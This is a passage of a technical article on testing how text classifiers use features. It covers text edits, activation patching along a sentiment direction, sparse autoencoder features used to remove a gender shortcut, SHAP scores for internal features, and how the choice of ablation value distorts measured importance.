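The two benchmarks measure different effects, so the results don't show that edits are a poor way to test a classifier. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's rating only through other properties, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender therefore changes those parts of the text too, and a classifier that ignored every mention of gender would still react. This kind of change helps predict gender's overall effect on the outcome. To find out whether the classifier uses gender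 itself, an investigator should change the gender and keep the education and experience the same.

### Changing an activation

A careful edit can distinguish the classifier that uses praise from the one that uses formality, but it doesn't show how either works inside. One way to look inside is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. If it can predict formality, the activations contain information about formality. But Gat and colleagues point out that a model can encode features without using all of them in its decisions, so an investigator also has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

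In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used a technique called activation patching. They ran a model on a text like "This movie was great" and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "This movie was terrible" and replaced one activation with the corresponding one saved from the first text. If the output became more positive, that activation carried information the model uses to judge sentiment.

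Replacing a whole activation has the same drawback as masking a word, because it changes every property that the activation represents. Tigges and colleagues instead looked for a single direction in the activations that distinguishes positive from negative adjectives, and changed the activation only along that direction. On pairs of phrases from real film reviews, the best direction reversed 53.5 percent of the answers of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction. The result depended heavily on how they found the direction, and one obtained by sorting the adjectives into two clusters reversed only 14.8 percent.

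The sentiment direction also gives evidence of how a model handles negation, which word scores can't. In "You never fail", GPT-2 first represents "fail" as negative, then as positive a few layers later. In 27 examples of this kind, between 78 and 100 percent of the values along the direction changed sign, depending on the method Tigges and colleagues used to find it. A high interaction score for "never" and "fail" would show that the words work together, while the change of sign suggests that the model reverses the sentiment of "fail".

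Information about a word can also move to other positions. Tigges and colleagues tested a larger Pythia model on film reviews that contained commas and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, and removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent. The model had evidently stored some of the sentiment of the surrounding words at the commas. Leave-one-out would assign the importance to words such as "excellent", which correctly identifies where the information enters but not where the model stores it.

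### Naming features with sparse autoencoders

Tigges and colleagues chose sentiment in advance. A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody has thought of. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large collection of directions, using only a few of them for any one activation. For an activation $h$, it gives

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i + \epsilon,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. People then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

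Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier. They had trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 features that contributed to its accuracy, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women from each profession, this raised the classifier's accuracy in identifying the profession from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The share of its predictions that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent.

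This is strong evidence that most of their judgements about the features were right, because they judged them without any labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses. Word scores might have exposed the same problem by highlighting "she". But deleting pronouns would have left the gender information in first names and other words, whereas turning off a gender feature affects all the words that activate it.

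The list of features depends on the autoencoder. In Marks and colleagues' models, the autoencoders failed to rebuild 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations, and nobody can name what that part contains. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the repair with a more specialised autoencoder, which improved accuracy by a further 1.7 percent. The new features explained some of what the general autoencoder had left out.

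### SHAP scores for internal features

After an autoencoder splits an activation into features, an investigator can score those features the same way as words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether these scores predict the effect of changing a feature. They used GPT-2 Small, sentences from film reviews, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer.

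Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to predict a review's sentiment from the features at the last token. The linear probe was 76.1 percent accurate, and the small neural network was 73.5 percent accurate. They then used SHAP and two gradient methods to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction. To measure the features' real effects inside GPT-2, they either set features to zero (ablation) or increased them (steering), and recorded the change in the difference between GPT-2's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

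The main test covered 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5 percent of sentences. "Importance" is the rank correlation between the size of a feature's average score and the size of its effect under steering. "Direction" also takes into account whether the score and the effect are positive or negative.

| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
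| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, neural probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |

(An asterisk marks results that remained statistically clear after a correction for the number of tests.)

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered but none of whether they made GPT-2 more positive or more negative, while the linear probe's weights gave some indication of direction but none of importance. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that ranking features by importance and identifying the direction of their effects are separate properties that need separate tests. On the neural probe, the three scoring methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

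The distinction between importance and direction is sound, but the experiment probably makes SHAP look worse at direction than it is. For the linear probe, the average SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\Phi_i = w_i\,\big(\bar f_i^{\text{ test}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ reference}}\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the probe's weight and the two averages are the feature's mean activity in 2,000 test sentences and 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the expected difference is zero. The sign of $\Phi_i$ then depends mostly on which sentences happened to be in the samples. Its size tends to be larger for features with large weights and variable activity, which may be why it still predicted importance.

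Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared the two kinds of score on 100 sentences, counting only the features active in each sentence and measuring effects by ablation. For direction, the correlations were weak with the sentence's own scores (0.14 and 0.09) and negative with the averages (−0.31 and −0.44). For importance, the averages did better with the neural probe (0.37 against 0.08), while the difference for the linear probe was not statistically clear.

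Some of the mismatch may come from the probes. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, so its scores describe what that probe does, but GPT-2 may use the same features differently when it predicts the next word. The results are also fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random selections of 20 features, no correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

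Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the text, by deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence or by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that the edit had changed than to randomly chosen ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for added clauses and 0.520 for deleted words. They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because the added clause was always at the end, next to the token where they measured the features, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

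### What should replace an activation?

Setting a feature to zero raises the same question as masking a word, because zero may also carry information that the rest of the model uses. Suppose a component of a network outputs 7 on positive reviews, 5 on neutral ones and 3 on negative ones. Replacing its output with zero gives later layers a value that signals a more negative review than any they have processed. Replacing it with the average can also distort the result. If 80 percent of the reviews are positive and the rest negative, the average is 6.2, which signals a mildly positive review every time. Zero is a more natural choice for the features of a sparse autoencoder, since most of them are inactive in most texts.

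Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how such choices affect claims about circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly perform a particular task. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how well the circuit performs on its own. Miller and colleagues found that apparently minor differences in how researchers disable the rest can greatly change the circuit's score.

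Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two reasons why replacing an activation harms a model. Deletion is the loss of information that the model needed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, when it makes the model treat the text as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average:

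$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x \text{ with } a \text{ in place of the component's output}),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M$ is the model and $L$ measures how far its altered prediction is from the original one.

No replacement chosen independently of the text does less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and each of those does at least as much as $a^*$. Zero, the average value and a value from another random text are all chosen independently of the text, so any damage they do beyond that of $a^*$ must be spoofing.

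That extra damage was large in GPT-2 Small. Li and Janson used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0 percent as much as using the average, and 17.7 percent as much as using a value from another text. Nearly nine tenths of that component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement.

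Optimal ablation takes more work, because Li and Janson have to train a constant for each component. The constant also depends on the texts they train it on. If those texts were mostly positive reviews, the best constant would probably favor the positive label, so the component would seem less important for a positive review than for a negative one. This matters more for explaining one decision than for measuring a component's average importance, which is the method's purpose.

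### Testing one hypothesis from both sides

Input tests don't need access to the model's internals, and a well-written edit measures how the model responds to a text that somebody might send it. Internal tests can show where a model represents a property and whether its output depends on that representation, but unlike input tests, they rely on a direction, an autoencoder or a person's interpretation of a feature, any of which could be wrong.

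A researcher with access to the activations can use both to test a single claim, such as that a classifier labels "The food was not bad" positive because it reverses the sentiment of "bad" internally.

1. Mask "not" and "bad" separately and together. An interaction would show that the classifier combines them.
2. Compare the review with "The food was so bad", which has the same number of words, and try other natural pairs, such as "not awful" and "so awful". If the label changes only for "bad", the classifier may have memorised a phrase.
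3. Find a sentiment direction using other texts, and check whether its value at "bad" becomes positive in later layers.
4. Run the classifier on "not bad", but replace that value with the one from "so bad". Repeat this with random directions as a check.

The last step connects the two kinds of evidence, because an investigator can compare its effect with that of editing the text. Let $m(x)$ be the log-odds of "positive" for the original text, $m(x')$ the log-odds for the edited text, and $m(x \mid a \leftarrow a')$ the log-odds for the original text with the activation from the edited one. The share of the edit's effect that passes through this activation is roughly

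$$\frac{m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x)}{m(x') - m(x)}.$$

If "not bad" scores +1, "so bad" scores −2 and the patched run scores −1.4, the share is 80 percent. That would be good evidence for the claim, especially if patching random directions had almost no effect. A share near zero would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might store the sentiment at another token, such as the full stop, or the direction might be wrong. The investigator should therefore try other positions and directions before rejecting the claim.

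A positive internal result can also mislead. If patching the sentiment direction reverses the label but no natural edit of the sentiment does, the patch may have put the network in a state that real text never produces. The classifier can respond to that direction, but there is little reason to think it uses the direction on ordinary reviews.
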